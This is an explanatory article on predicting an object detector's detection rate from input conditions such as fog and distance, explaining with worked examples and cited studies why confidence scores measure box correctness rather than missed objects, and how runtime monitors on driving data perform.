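# Predicting an object detector's detection rate from input conditions, and why its confidence scores measure something else

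## What are a detection rate, a confidence score and an input condition?

An object detector is a program that locates objects in a camera image or a lidar scan, which measures distances with laser pulses. It gives each object it detects a class, such as car, pedestrian or cyclist, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use the resulting list to plan their movements. An object the detector misses is not on the list and has no score, so a miss "leaves no trace at run time" (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*).

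The detection rate, which statisticians call recall, is the fraction of the objects present that a detector finds. The miss rate is one minus the detection rate. Measuring either requires a record of what was there, usually hand-drawn boxes around every object, and a moving car has no such record. The car does have some information about its input conditions, which are properties of the scene or image that affect detection, such as fog, darkness, blur, distance and crowding. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the detection rate from these conditions.

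### From a camera frame to a list of boxes

In an invented example, a car's front camera captures a frame showing three cars and two pedestrians. The detector first produces far more candidate boxes than there are objects. Each box is a rectangle with a class and a score. Taylor and colleagues ran YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, on everyday photographs and kept every box that scored at least 0.001. After they removed duplicates, an average of 50.8 boxes per image remained, with a maximum of 741.

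Duplicates arise because several candidates land on the same object. Non-maximum suppression, the usual remedy, keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes others that overlap it too much. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones, and Taylor and colleagues set the limit for duplicates at 0.5. In a crowd, a correct box around one person may be deleted as a duplicate because it overlaps a neighbour's box too much. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report in *Ultralytics YOLO26* that most detectors built on convolutional networks still need non-maximum suppression, though their own newer model outputs one box per object directly.

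In the example frame, five boxes survive.

| Box | Class | Score | What it covers | IoU with that object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | car | 0.92 | car at 12 m | 0.85 |
| 2 | pedestrian | 0.81 | pedestrian at 15 m | 0.70 |
| 3 | car | 0.64 | car at 25 m | 0.58 |
| 4 | pedestrian | 0.40 | a signpost | none |
| 5 | car | 0.18 | car at 60 m | 0.55 |

The second pedestrian, at 40 m, has no box at all.

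Finally, the score threshold is a number that an engineer chooses, and the software discards every box that scores below it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that developers commonly pick the value that gives the best F1 (a compromise between misses and false alarms, defined below). Thresholds vary considerably. The YOLOv8x software has a default of 0.25, while Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Object criticality for safer navigation*, chose 0.55 for a detector called REG because that value gave the best planned driving paths. In one street scene they describe, REG produced a box for a bus, but the score was below 0.55, so the software discarded the box and planned a path as if the bus were not there.

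A score of 0.8 means "80% likely to be right" only if the detector is well calibrated, so that about 80% of all boxes scored 0.8 are correct. Many detectors are not well calibrated. In *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) put a detector on a four-legged inspection robot. They saw scores below 0.6 for objects in plain view and good light, and had to set their threshold at 0.12. Even good calibration describes only the boxes the detector outputs, not the objects it misses.

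### Counting hits and misses

To grade a detector, an evaluator compares its boxes with the hand-drawn ones, usually starting from the highest score. A box counts as a true positive if it clears the score threshold, has the right class and overlaps an annotated object by at least a set IoU, often 0.5. Any other box above the threshold is a false positive, including a second box on an object that already has a match (*Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning*, 2023). An annotated object with no match is a false negative, or miss. Evaluators don't count true negatives, because any image contains infinitely many boxes that a detector is right to leave out (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, 2022).

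With a score threshold of 0.25 and an IoU limit of 0.5, the example frame has three true positives (boxes 1 to 3), one false positive (the signpost) and two misses (the far car and the far pedestrian). From these counts follow:

- precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct: 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75
- recall, which is the detection rate: 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.60
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

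Most published comparisons of detectors use a different number, mean average precision (mAP). For one class, the evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, notes precision and recall at each step, and adds up the precisions, weighting each by the gain in recall at that step. This gives the average precision, and mAP is its mean over classes. For cars in the example, the three boxes in order of score are all correct, so precision stays at 1 while recall climbs to 1, and the average precision is a perfect 1.0. For pedestrians, the first box is correct and brings recall to one half; the next is the signpost, and recall never rises again, which leaves 0.5. The mAP is 0.75. (Many benchmarks also average over ten IoU limits from 0.50 to 0.95, per *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021).)

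The average precision for cars is perfect even though the detector missed one car in three in the count above, because average precision includes the box scored 0.18, which a threshold of 0.25 discards. Taylor and colleagues object to mAP for this reason, because it sums over all thresholds and does not state which one is in use. Whatever the threshold, an mAP of 0.75 does not mean that the detector finds 75% of objects.

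### The settings behind a detection rate

Nor does the example frame have a single detection rate. Each row below changes one setting from the first.

| Setting | Found / present | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.25, IoU 0.5, all objects | 3 / 5 | 0.60 |
| Threshold 0.15 | 4 / 5 | 0.80 |
| Threshold 0.70 | 2 / 5 | 0.40 |
| IoU 0.75 | 1 / 5 | 0.20 |
| Pedestrians only | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
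| Objects within 30 m only | 3 / 3 | 1.00 |

Every row uses the same detector and image, so a detection rate means little without the score threshold, matching rule, object classes and distance range.

The same happens with real data, though the changes are smaller. In *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026) ran a small person detector on photographs, most of which they had degraded with noise, blur, simulated weather and similar effects. With the threshold fixed at 0.264, the detector found 51.2% of the people. When a second program chose a threshold for each image, generally a lower one, the detector found 56.6%, but precision fell from 0.888 to 0.799 and false alarms rose from 0.148 to 0.327 per image.

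Matching rules also differ between datasets. In *nuScenes* (2019), a large driving dataset, a box matches an object if their centres are within a set distance on the ground (0.5, 1, 2 or 4 m), regardless of overlap. According to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026), the official nuScenes protocol counts vehicles only up to 50 m away, pedestrians and two-wheelers up to 40 m, and traffic cones and barriers up to 30 m. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) follows nuScenes in matching by centre distance because a lidar may catch only a few points on one side of an object, which makes overlap an unstable test. It requires a score of at least 0.3 and centres within 2 m. Researchers also choose which classes to treat as the same. Taylor and colleagues group cars and trucks together because they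 do not regard mistaking a truck for a car as a safety miss.

### Pooled and averaged rates

With more than one frame, we must also choose whether to average the frames' detection rates or pool their objects. Suppose a detector finds the only object in one frame and 5 of 10 in another. The mean of the two rates is (1.0 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, while the pooled rate is 6 / 11 ≈ 0.55. The mean weights every frame equally, but crowded frames count more in the pooled rate because it weights every object equally.

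The pooled figure can also be higher than the average. In three missions, Kafkasyali and colleagues' robot found 8 of 8, 3 of 5 and 3 of 4 target objects. The three rates average 78.3%, but the pooled rate is 14 / 17, or 82.4%, because the robot did best in the mission with the most objects. The choice between averaging and pooling can decide whether a method seems to work. Becker and colleagues compared their image-by-image thresholds with one low threshold for all images. Averaged over 18 types of image condition, their thresholds raised F1 from 0.6536 to 0.6604. Pooled over all detections, F1 rose from 0.6617 to 0.6622, a gain they could not distinguish from zero.

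*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations from more than 70 specialists in biomedical image analysis, reports that machine-learning researchers typically pool objects across images. It recommends averaging per image in many cases, partly because objects in the same image are not independent.

Recall is undefined for a frame without objects, because it would be 0 / 0. *Metrics reloaded* advises leaving such frames out when averaging recall; false alarms in them still count against precision. The advice matters for driving, where empty roads are common. If two empty frames are added to the pair above, the average stays at 0.75 when they are left out, rises to 0.875 when each is scored as 1, and falls to 0.375 when each is scored as 0, although the detector has done nothing different. Pooling avoids the problem, because an empty frame adds nothing to either total.

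### Input conditions and the expected detection rate

Some input conditions describe the whole scene and others describe a single object. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026), a study of lidar detectors in winter, treats snowfall and traffic density as scene conditions, and an object's distance, its size and the number of laser points that hit it as object conditions. The study found, against expectation, that detectors did better in frames with heavier snowfall. Falling snow did some harm, since filtering it out raised average precision on one of the two datasets. But the cars in the snowier frames had more laser points on them, perhaps because settled snow reflects the laser better than bare paint. Point count and distance mattered most to whether a detector found a car, while snowfall itself hardly mattered. A label such as "heavy snow" can therefore stand in for another condition,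 and a prediction based on the label may fail where the two are not correlated.

Distance has a more predictable effect, though the size of the effect depends on the object. Kafkasyali and colleagues' detector found trash cans in over 90% of frames out to 6 m but rarely found bottles beyond 3.5 m. Object size does not fully explain such differences, because the detector found number plates in 25% of frames at best, against 52% for bottles, even though number plates are larger. A vehicle can observe that it is dark but not how far away a missed pedestrian is, so it can only estimate how likely it would be to detect one at a given distance, such as 40 m.

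The expected detection rate is the detection rate one predicts for given input conditions without knowing the true objects. Write x for the conditions, *present* for the number of annotated objects in a frame, *found* for the number of those that the detector finds, and E[ · | x ] for the mean over all frames taken in conditions x. The two ways of combining frames give two definitions:

- averaged: E[found / present | x], over frames with at least one object
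- pooled: E[found | x] / E[present | x]

The averaged form is the fraction of objects we expect the detector to find in a typical frame, and the pooled form is the chance that it finds an object picked at random from all those present in such conditions. Over frames with at least one object, the pooled form equals the averaged form plus a correction, which is the covariance between *present* and *found / present* divided by the mean of *present*. For the two frames above, the correction is −1.125 / 5.5, or about −0.20, which lowers the rate from 0.75 to 0.55. If crowded frames are neither harder nor easier than sparse ones within the same conditions, the covariance is zero and the two forms agree.

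Both forms depend on the settings in the earlier table, and Becker and colleagues accordingly treat recall as a function of the score threshold as well as the condition. They also allow for doubt about the condition itself. If an image is 70% likely to come from fog, where the detector finds half the objects, and 30% likely to come from clear air, where it finds 80%, the expected detection rate is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.59. Such a number describes many frames and cannot come true in every one. In a frame with a single pedestrian the actual rate is either 0 or 1. (How researchers fit a model that produces these numbers is a separate matter.)

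### Monitors, shift and the operational design domain

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks whether the detector is working well enough while the system is running. Becker and colleagues sort monitors by what they assess: whether the input looks unusual, whether the reported boxes are reliable, or how well the detector performs in the current conditions. A monitor that estimates the expected detection rate belongs to the last group.

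Researchers often grade monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen failure frame above a randomly chosen good one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC needs true negatives, so *Metrics reloaded* rules it out for individual boxes. It works for whole frames once someone has defined which frames count as failures.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is used on. For example, Taylor and colleagues used clear daytime frames from BDD100K, a dataset of dashcam footage, to set a score threshold at which the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. With the same threshold, the detector missed 28 to 36% of objects at night.

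Developers limit a system's exposure to shift by restricting where and when it may drive. Its operational design domain is the set of operating conditions they designed it for, a definition that BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) takes from the engineering standard SAE J3016. One domain might cover only slow traffic on access-controlled freeways in fair weather. The University of York's safety guidance, *Defining the operating environment*, adds that the vehicle must detect when these conditions no longer hold, then hand control back to a human driver or bring itself to a safe state.

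## Why do confidence scores not reveal how many objects were missed?

The case for estimating the detection rate separately, rather than relying on the confidence scores the detector already outputs for every frame, rests on four claims. First, a score describes a reported box, not an object. Second, scores can be accurate no matter how many objects the detector misses. Third, the low-scoring boxes that the software discards account for only some of the missed objects. Fourth, no scores exist until the detector has run. There is an objection to each claim, and the strongest concerns the discarded boxes.

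### Two conditional probabilities

A calibrated score starts from a box, and a detection rate starts from an object:

- calibrated score: P(box is correct | detector reported it with score s) = s
- detection rate: P(detector finds the object | object is present)

The average confidence score and the detection rate both depend on the number of correct boxes. Averaging the scores amounts to dividing that number by the number of boxes reported. The detection rate divides it by the number of objects present, which the software cannot count.

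If a detector reports four boxes, each scored 0.9, and its scores are perfectly calibrated, we should expect 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 of the boxes to be correct, however many objects are in view.

| Objects present | Expected finds | Expected misses | Precision | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 12 | 3.6 | 8.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The four scores are the same in both rows. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) therefore define a detector's calibration by its precision at each score. They write that calibration to recall is "not possible in a black-box setting", because missed objects have no score.

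One objection is that missed objects could be given a score of zero. Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023) do this in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*. They call a detector locally calibrated if the scores of its reported boxes are accurate, and globally calibrated if the scores are also accurate in the parts of the image where it reported nothing. One of their global measures adds (1 − s)² for each correct box with score s, s² for each false one and 1 for each miss. In the invented example, this measure is 0.76 with 4 objects and 8.76 with 12, while the local calibration error is zero both times.

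Their tests on real detectors gave the same result. They added artificial misses to a YOLOv5 detector's output on everyday photographs, until the added misses equalled the original hits, false alarms and misses combined. The usual calibration error did not change. They also blurred the images and added noise in five steps. As the images got worse, the usual error rose slightly and then fell, while the global measures kept rising and nearly doubled on one dataset. However, computing a global measure requires annotations, which are not available in a moving car.

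Better calibration does not recover the missed objects either. Conde and colleagues replaced each score with the precision they had measured for boxes with similar scores. This reduced the usual calibration error on unaltered images but did not improve the global measures. Taylor and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from two earlier studies. Oksuz and colleagues tested a detector on dashcam images from an unfamiliar dataset, and most of its errors were missed objects. Kuzucu and colleagues found that recalibration improved the scores in simulated fog, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

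The usual calibration error can even fall when a detector misses more objects. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (Park, Sobolewski and Azizan, 2024), an engineer who picks the score threshold with the lowest calibration error will tend to discard nearly all the boxes, because missed objects add nothing to the error.

Confidence scores may still correlate with the number of missed objects. Fog that hides some cars may also lower the scores of the cars the detector still finds, in which case low scores would be a useful warning of missed cars. How well this works on driving data is an empirical question.

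### Estimating the detection rate from all the scores

A defender of scores can go further and use the boxes below the threshold, which hint at missed objects. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* supplies a basis for this. *Object Detection as Probabilistic Set Prediction* (2022) treats each box as an object that may or may not exist, and notes that existing probabilistic detectors already output the numbers needed. If each score is the probability that a distinct object exists, the scores add up to an expected number of objects. (The sum is valid even if the boxes are not independent.) Write K for the sum of the kept scores and D for the sum of the discarded ones. Then

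estimated detection rate = K / (K + D)

Suppose the four kept boxes come with six discarded ones, three scored 0.2 and three scored 0.1. Then K = 3.6, D = 0.9 and the estimate, which requires no annotation, is 3.6 / 4.5 = 0.80.

*Query-Based Hard-Image Retrieval for Object Detection at Test Time* (Ayers, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2022) turns the same idea into a practical method called score sampling. The method collects every box that scores at least 0.05 and draws a pretend set of true objects, including each box with a probability equal to its score. It then compares the boxes above the threshold with the pretend objects, counts the misses, and averages over ten draws. The paper uses the result to rank images by errors such as the number or size of missed objects. A crowded image can have many misses and still a good detection rate, so the number of misses does not give the detection rate.

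Now suppose three more objects were present but produced no candidate box. The expected total is now 7.5, and the true rate is 3.6 / 7.5 = 0.48. The scores have not changed, so the estimate is still 0.80. The formula assumes that every object has a candidate box, that the scores are calibrated, and that no object is counted twice.

Calibration has to hold for the discarded boxes too, and researchers test those least. Conde and colleagues left out boxes scored below 0.1 when they computed calibration errors from boxes grouped by score, and Park and colleagues report that earlier studies often left out everything below 0.3. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that so many low-scoring boxes cluster near zero that they dominate the average. Having so many of these boxes also makes D sensitive to small errors in their scores. Taylor and colleagues'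 detector produced about 51 candidates per image. If 45 discarded boxes have scores that sum to 0.9, an average error of 0.01 per box changes D by half, and the estimate could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89.

Ayers and colleagues found all four of their detectors overconfident over most of the score range. This distorts the estimated detection rate, K / (K + D), when kept and discarded boxes are miscalibrated differently. If every score were too high by the same factor, the factor would cancel out. In a test on cars, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Failing to Learn*, had to set a threshold of 0.98 for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, because it produced so many false positives with high scores. Such false positives inflate K and make the estimated detection rate too high.

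Object size can also matter. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) reports that detectors searching for objects named in free text needed a threshold of 0.129 to find half of the small objects, 3.7 times lower than for large ones. A single threshold therefore discards small objects first. If their boxes are right more often than their low scores imply, D is too small and the estimate is again too high. Raising the scores of small boxes improved recall among the ten top-ranked boxes, but it lowered average precision from 0.500 to 0.476 because more false boxes also moved up the ranking.

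Duplicates are a problem if a discarded box covers an object that a kept box has already found. Calibrated scores account for this only if calibration treated a second box on the same object as wrong. If it treated any box that covers an object as correct, summing the scores counts that object twice.

Detectors based on transformers, a newer type of neural network, output a fixed number of boxes, often several hundred. Park and colleagues found that training leads these detectors to give one box per object a calibrated score and to push the scores of the other boxes towards zero, even when those boxes are well placed. A low score may therefore belong to a doubtful object or to an extra box around an obvious one, and the output does not show which.

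Park and colleagues also derive the score that training favours when it is unclear which box will be matched to the object. For a box with probability P of being the match, the score is P / (P + w(1 − P)), where w is the reduced weight of background in training, for example 0.1. If ten boxes each had P = 0.1 for the same object, each would score 0.53, and the scores would add up to 5.3 even though there is only one object. This is an extreme case, since usually one box has a P close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, which makes the sum about right.

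### Where detectors lose objects

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) traced each miss to the part of the detector that caused it, which helps show how many missed objects really have no candidate. The paper compared two designs, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet. Faster R-CNN first proposes about 1,000 regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box. RetinaNet skips the proposal step and classifies a dense grid of boxes (163,206 in a 640 × 480 image). Both designs finish with non-maximum suppression.

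Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of 36,335 objects on COCO, a benchmark of everyday photographs, and RetinaNet missed 32.7%, with a score threshold of 0.3 and an IoU threshold of 0.5. Another table in the paper gives 30.0% for Faster R-CNN.

| What went wrong | What remains | Faster R-CNN | RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No proposed region overlapped the object enough | no well-placed box | 20.0% | 5.9% |
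| A region did, but the adjustment moved the box off the object | a misplaced box | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Every well-placed box scored below 0.3 for all classes | a discarded box | 58.2% | 77.9% |
| A well-placed box reached 0.3, but only for a wrong class | a box with the wrong label | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Non-maximum suppression deleted the correct box and kept a worse-placed one with a higher score | a badly placed neighbour | 7.1% | 6.6% |

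These figures support the argument for using scores. Only a fifth of Faster R-CNN's misses, or about 6% of all objects, had no proposal, and RetinaNet had no proposal for about 2% of all objects. If every other object had contributed fully to K + D, the estimated detection rate for Faster R-CNN would have been about 0.76 against a true 0.71, a much smaller gap than in the invented example. Objects without a proposal made up a smaller share of misses on a set of low-light photographs from the internet, at 7.1% for Faster R-CNN and zero for RetinaNet.

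A well-placed box is little help if its score is close to zero. Miller and colleagues count a box as discarded whether it scored 0.29 or 0.001. A pedestrian whose best box scored 0.001 adds 0.001 to D, and score sampling ignores that box because its score is below the 0.05 floor. Candidate boxes may still contain useful information about misses, but extracting it probably takes a trained model rather than summing their scores.

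The causes of misses also vary with the setting. When a humanoid robot viewed household objects held at odd angles, confusion between classes became the main cause. In underground scenes recorded by search robots, Faster R-CNN classified the object as background in 82.8% of its misses, and RetinaNet did so in 94.6%. An engineer who corrected K / (K + D) with a factor measured on photographs would therefore have little reason to trust the result underground.

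Confusion between classes needs to be treated separately from missed objects, because the statistics can count it as a miss even when the detector has found the object. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a night scene in which Faster R-CNN put a box around a train with an IoU of 0.917 and labelled it a bus with confidence 0.999. An evaluator who requires the right class would record a missed train and a false bus, but the planner would still receive a box around a large vehicle in the right place. The scene shows that a confidence score can be badly wrong, but it is not evidence that the detector leaves objects without a box.

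The more dangerous case is when the detector returns an empty result although objects are present, which *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) calls a silent failure. If there are no discarded boxes either, K and D are both zero and the estimate is 0 / 0, the same as for an empty road.

### Can a detector score empty space?

The objections so far apply to detectors that score only boxes, and a different design might avoid them. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) describes a detector that estimates, for every pixel, how densely object centres are expected there. Adding this density over a region gives Λ, the expected number of centres in the region. The detector models the centres as a Poisson process, so the chance that the region contains none is exp(−Λ). That chance is 95% when Λ = 0.05 and 37% when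 Λ = 1. Over the whole image, Λ is the expected number of objects, which gives an estimate of the detection rate's denominator that ordinary scores don't provide.

The test used 50 random patches per image from German street scenes. For patches of 1,000 pixels, one version's predicted chance of finding no object centre differed from the observed frequency by 0.003 on average. A comparison method that multiplied together the pixels' probabilities of being road was off by 0.22. Predicting whether a patch would overlap any part of an object's box was harder, with errors of 0.07 to 0.11 across three versions. These three versions were somewhat worse at detection than Faster R-CNN, with an mAP of 49% to 55% against its 59%.

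This challenges the claim that a detector cannot account for objects it has no box for. In principle, even a pedestrian completely hidden by fog could count towards Λ, because the network could learn how often pedestrians stand in such places. But it would need training on foggy images in which the hidden pedestrians are annotated. The street-scene test used training and test images from the same dataset, so it does not show whether the estimates stay accurate in unfamiliar weather.

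Engineers who track objects over time already model undetected objects separately. The filter in *Multi-Object Tracking using Poisson Multi-Bernoulli Mixture Filtering for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) has one distribution for detected objects and another for undetected ones. *OptiPMB* (2025), a tracker of the same family, sets an object's detection probability according to how much other objects hide it. In their standard form, such filters multiply the expected number of undetected objects by one minus the detection probability when the detector finds nothing. For example, if the expected number of undetected pedestrians at a crossing is 0.5 and the detector finds none, that number falls to 0.05 when the detection probability is 0.9, but only to 0.35 when it is 0.3. The filter therefore needs the detection probability to determine how much caution an empty detection list warrants.

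### Evidence from outside the frame

Ramanagopal and colleagues argue that we can assume a detector already uses as much of the information in a single image as it can, so evidence of its mistakes should come from elsewhere. They compared each frame with neighbouring frames and with the view from a second camera. If the detector finds a car in one frame but not in the next, the car is probably still there and the detector has missed it. The comparison cannot reveal a car that the detector misses in every frame and from both cameras.

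A model that predicts detection rate from input conditions relies on earlier images in which people annotated the objects. If the detector found half the pedestrians in foggy test images, that is a reason to expect about half in similar fog, whatever the scores of the boxes it reports. An engineer could also use the annotated images to fit a model from scores to measured detection rates, and such a model might well be better. It would still need the annotations, because the scores alone don't show how they relate to missed objects. Scores and conditions can also go into the same model.

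Expected conditions can be used to predict the detection rate before a camera records any frames, whereas confidence scores exist only after the detector has processed a frame. Li and colleagues point out that a detector has not yet produced any boxes in weather where nobody has tested it. Suppose an operator must decide at noon whether a driverless shuttle may run at six, when fog is forecast. There are no evening frames to score, but the operator can look up how the detector did in comparable fog and darkness.

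Once the shuttle is moving, the advantage largely disappears, because the detector produces new scores many times a second. The forecast may also be wrong, and it is of little use if nobody has tested the detector in similar conditions. It covers fog and nightfall but not how many people will be standing behind parked vans. It can help the operator decide whether to send the shuttle out, but it can't show whether the detector has missed someone in a particular frame.

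## How well do confidence scores warn of missed objects in driving data?

In the most direct test on driving data, the highest confidence score in a frame was a worse guide to missed objects than random guessing. Most studies that report better results for confidence scores test whether a reported box is correct or whether a frame is unlike the detector's training images, not whether the detector missed an object.

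### Lidar frames with a missed object

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) looked for signals that could identify, at run time, the frames in which a lidar detector had missed an object. It used nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long and annotated twice a second. The detector was an unmodified CenterPoint, an established design.

A frame counted as a failure if the detector missed at least one road user in a 50 m long corridor ahead of the vehicle, extending 5.5 m to either side. An object counted as found if the detector reported a box of the right class with a score above 0.1 and a centre within 3 m of the object. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 (15.25%) were failures. The study therefore predicted a yes/no label rather than a detection rate, so missing one car out of twenty counted the same as missing the only car. *LFA* (2026), which describes a monitor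 for camera images, uses the same kind of label because a frame's mean average precision can hide a single missed object.

Yatbaz and colleagues took CenterPoint's highest confidence score in each frame and treated a low value as a warning. They compared this warning with signals from the detector's activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output.

| Warning signal | AUROC | False-alarm rate when catching 95% of failures |
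|---|---|---|
| Low maximum score | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Low maximum score, averaged over four frames | 0.423 | 95.9% |
| Activations unlike those of failure-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| Monitor trained on activations, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Monitor trained on activations, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The maximum score had an AUROC below 0.5, so it was slightly worse than chance at separating failures from good frames, and averaging it over time did not help. It was also useless as an alarm, because the threshold that had worked best on separate validation frames flagged 98.4% of the failures but also 99.0% of the good frames.

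### Why the maximum score pointed the wrong way

Yatbaz and colleagues think the likely reason is that frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and frames with more objects tend to have a higher maximum score. In an invented example, a detector has a 95% chance of finding each object, and its box scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.9.

| Objects in the frame | Expected detection rate | Chance of at least one miss | Average maximum score |
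|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 10% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 95% | 40% | 0.85 |

The busy frame is four times as likely to count as a failure, although the detector is just as good at finding objects in it. Its maximum score is also higher, so a monitor that flags low scores will flag the quiet frame first. A monitor that flagged high maximum scores instead would have had an AUROC of 1 − 0.436 = 0.564 on the nuScenes frames, probably by picking out heavy traffic.

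*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) reports a controlled robotics experiment that supports the idea that other objects can keep the maximum score up when the target is hidden. In simulated scenes, a named object such as a soup can was hidden behind a growing wall of other food items. As the number of items rose from 3 to 12, the share of scenes in which the camera could see the target fell from 100% to 12%. The maximum score of Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects named in text, averaged 0.40 with both 3 and 12 items, because it was detecting similar objects beside the target. Another detector, OWLv2, gave lower scores when the target was hidden, and its maximum score separated hidden from visible targets with an AUROC of 0.76, so the maximum score can be useful with some detectors. The experiment also differs from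 driving in that the robot was looking for one particular object, whereas a car has to find all of them.

The nuScenes result rules out only the maximum score as a way of summarising a frame. If a frame contains a car scored 0.9 and a doubtful pedestrian scored 0.15, the maximum is 0.9 and the pedestrian does not affect it. A count of doubtful boxes, or the estimate K / (K + D) from kept and discarded scores, would include the pedestrian. Such boxes can be common: in a test of a drone detector, *SparseVoxelDet* (2026) reports that 67.6% of 15,215 missed objects had a box that scored below the threshold of 0.25, and that only 2% had no overlapping box.

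Yatbaz and colleagues also defined failure in a way that made the test hard for scores of any kind. They accepted boxes scored as low as 0.1, so a pedestrian whose box scored between 0.1 and 0.3 would count as found. At a more usual threshold of 0.3, the same pedestrian would be a miss, and the low-scoring box would be evidence of it. The failures that remain at 0.1 are mostly those where the detector produced almost nothing or put its box more than 3 m away. Scores may therefore not do as badly for a detector run at 0.3.

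### A monitor trained on internal activations

The monitor with an AUROC of 0.704 uses the activations from two early stages of CenterPoint's network. Together these stages produce 384 channels, each a map of the surroundings that responds to some learned pattern. The monitor summarises each channel by its mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles, which gives 1,920 numbers per frame. A small network takes these numbers from four consecutive frames, spanning 1.5 seconds, and outputs a probability that the detector has missed something in the latest frame. Yatbaz and colleagues trained this network on 22,507 annotated frames from other scenes. It runs in only 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the time to extract and summarise the activations.

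The monitor's false alarms are a serious problem. To catch 95% of the failures, it has to flag 75.9% of the good frames as well. On the test set this means about 870 failures caught and 3,870 false alarms, so 18% of the alarms are real, compared with 15% if it flagged every frame. When it is set to catch half of the failures, it flags 23.9% of the good frames, and about 27% of its alarms are real. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe the monitor as a lightweight supplement to other evidence, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

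The comparison with confidence was also uneven. The monitor was trained on thousands of labelled failures, while the maximum score came straight from the detector, with only its alarm threshold tuned. A fairer comparison would train a similar network on the full list of scores and add a monitor that only counts the reported boxes. The counting monitor matters because activations probably contain information about how crowded a scene is, and crowding alone raises the chance of at least one miss. Without it, it is unclear how much of the 0.704 comes from recognising difficult objects rather than crowded scenes.

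The figure of 0.704 may be optimistic, because it was the best result when Yatbaz and colleagues tried all seven combinations of three network stages on the test frames. The worst combination still reached 0.637, so this makes little difference to the comparison with confidence. The study also used only one detector and one dataset, and the reported spread of ±0.003 covers repeated training runs but not different choices of scenes.

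The monitor predicted future misses about as well as current ones. The version with all three stages had an AUROC of 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead. These scores don't necessarily show that the monitor gives early warning, because an object the detector misses now is often one it will still miss half a second later, as the paper acknowledges.

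### Recognising unfamiliar images

The most favourable evidence for scores is older and concerns unfamiliar images. In 2023, Oksuz, Joy and Dokania proposed in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration* that a detector should be able to reject a whole image it cannot handle. To decide whether to reject an image, they measured its uncertainty as the average of one minus the score over its three highest-scoring boxes.

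The driving test used two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ATSS, trained on street images from the nuImages dataset. The task was to distinguish 45,000 dashcam images in a separate test set, BDD45K, from 110,000 images of other things, including wildlife and house numbers. The three-box average separated the two groups very well, with an AUROC of 0.973 for Faster R-CNN and 0.976 for ATSS.

Oksuz and colleagues also tested the single highest score, the signal that failed on nuScenes, and it reached 0.960 and 0.957. The two studies used different sensors, detectors and datasets, so this is not a controlled comparison. The difference still makes sense, because the images to be rejected in the Oksuz study contained none of the objects the detectors had learned to find. The detectors had nothing to miss and were unlikely to give any box a high score. On a foggy street with three visible cars and one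 invisible cyclist, the cars can keep the highest score high even though the detector misses the cyclist.

The test rules required the detectors to accept such a street. Oksuz and colleagues degraded the dashcam images with artificial fog, blur, noise and similar effects. They counted it as an error if a detector rejected an image with mild or moderate damage, but allowed it to either accept or reject a severely damaged one.

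The results depended heavily on how the scores were combined. When Oksuz and colleagues added up the uncertainties of all boxes instead of averaging the best three, the AUROC fell to 0.271 for Faster R-CNN and 0.188 for ATSS, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. They attribute this to the many low-scoring boxes that detectors produce around a few real objects. A sum also grows with the number of boxes, so a street full of traffic may get a higher uncertainty than a photograph of a bird. Crowding therefore seems to have distorted this measure too, but in the opposite direction from nuScenes, where busy frames looked too safe.

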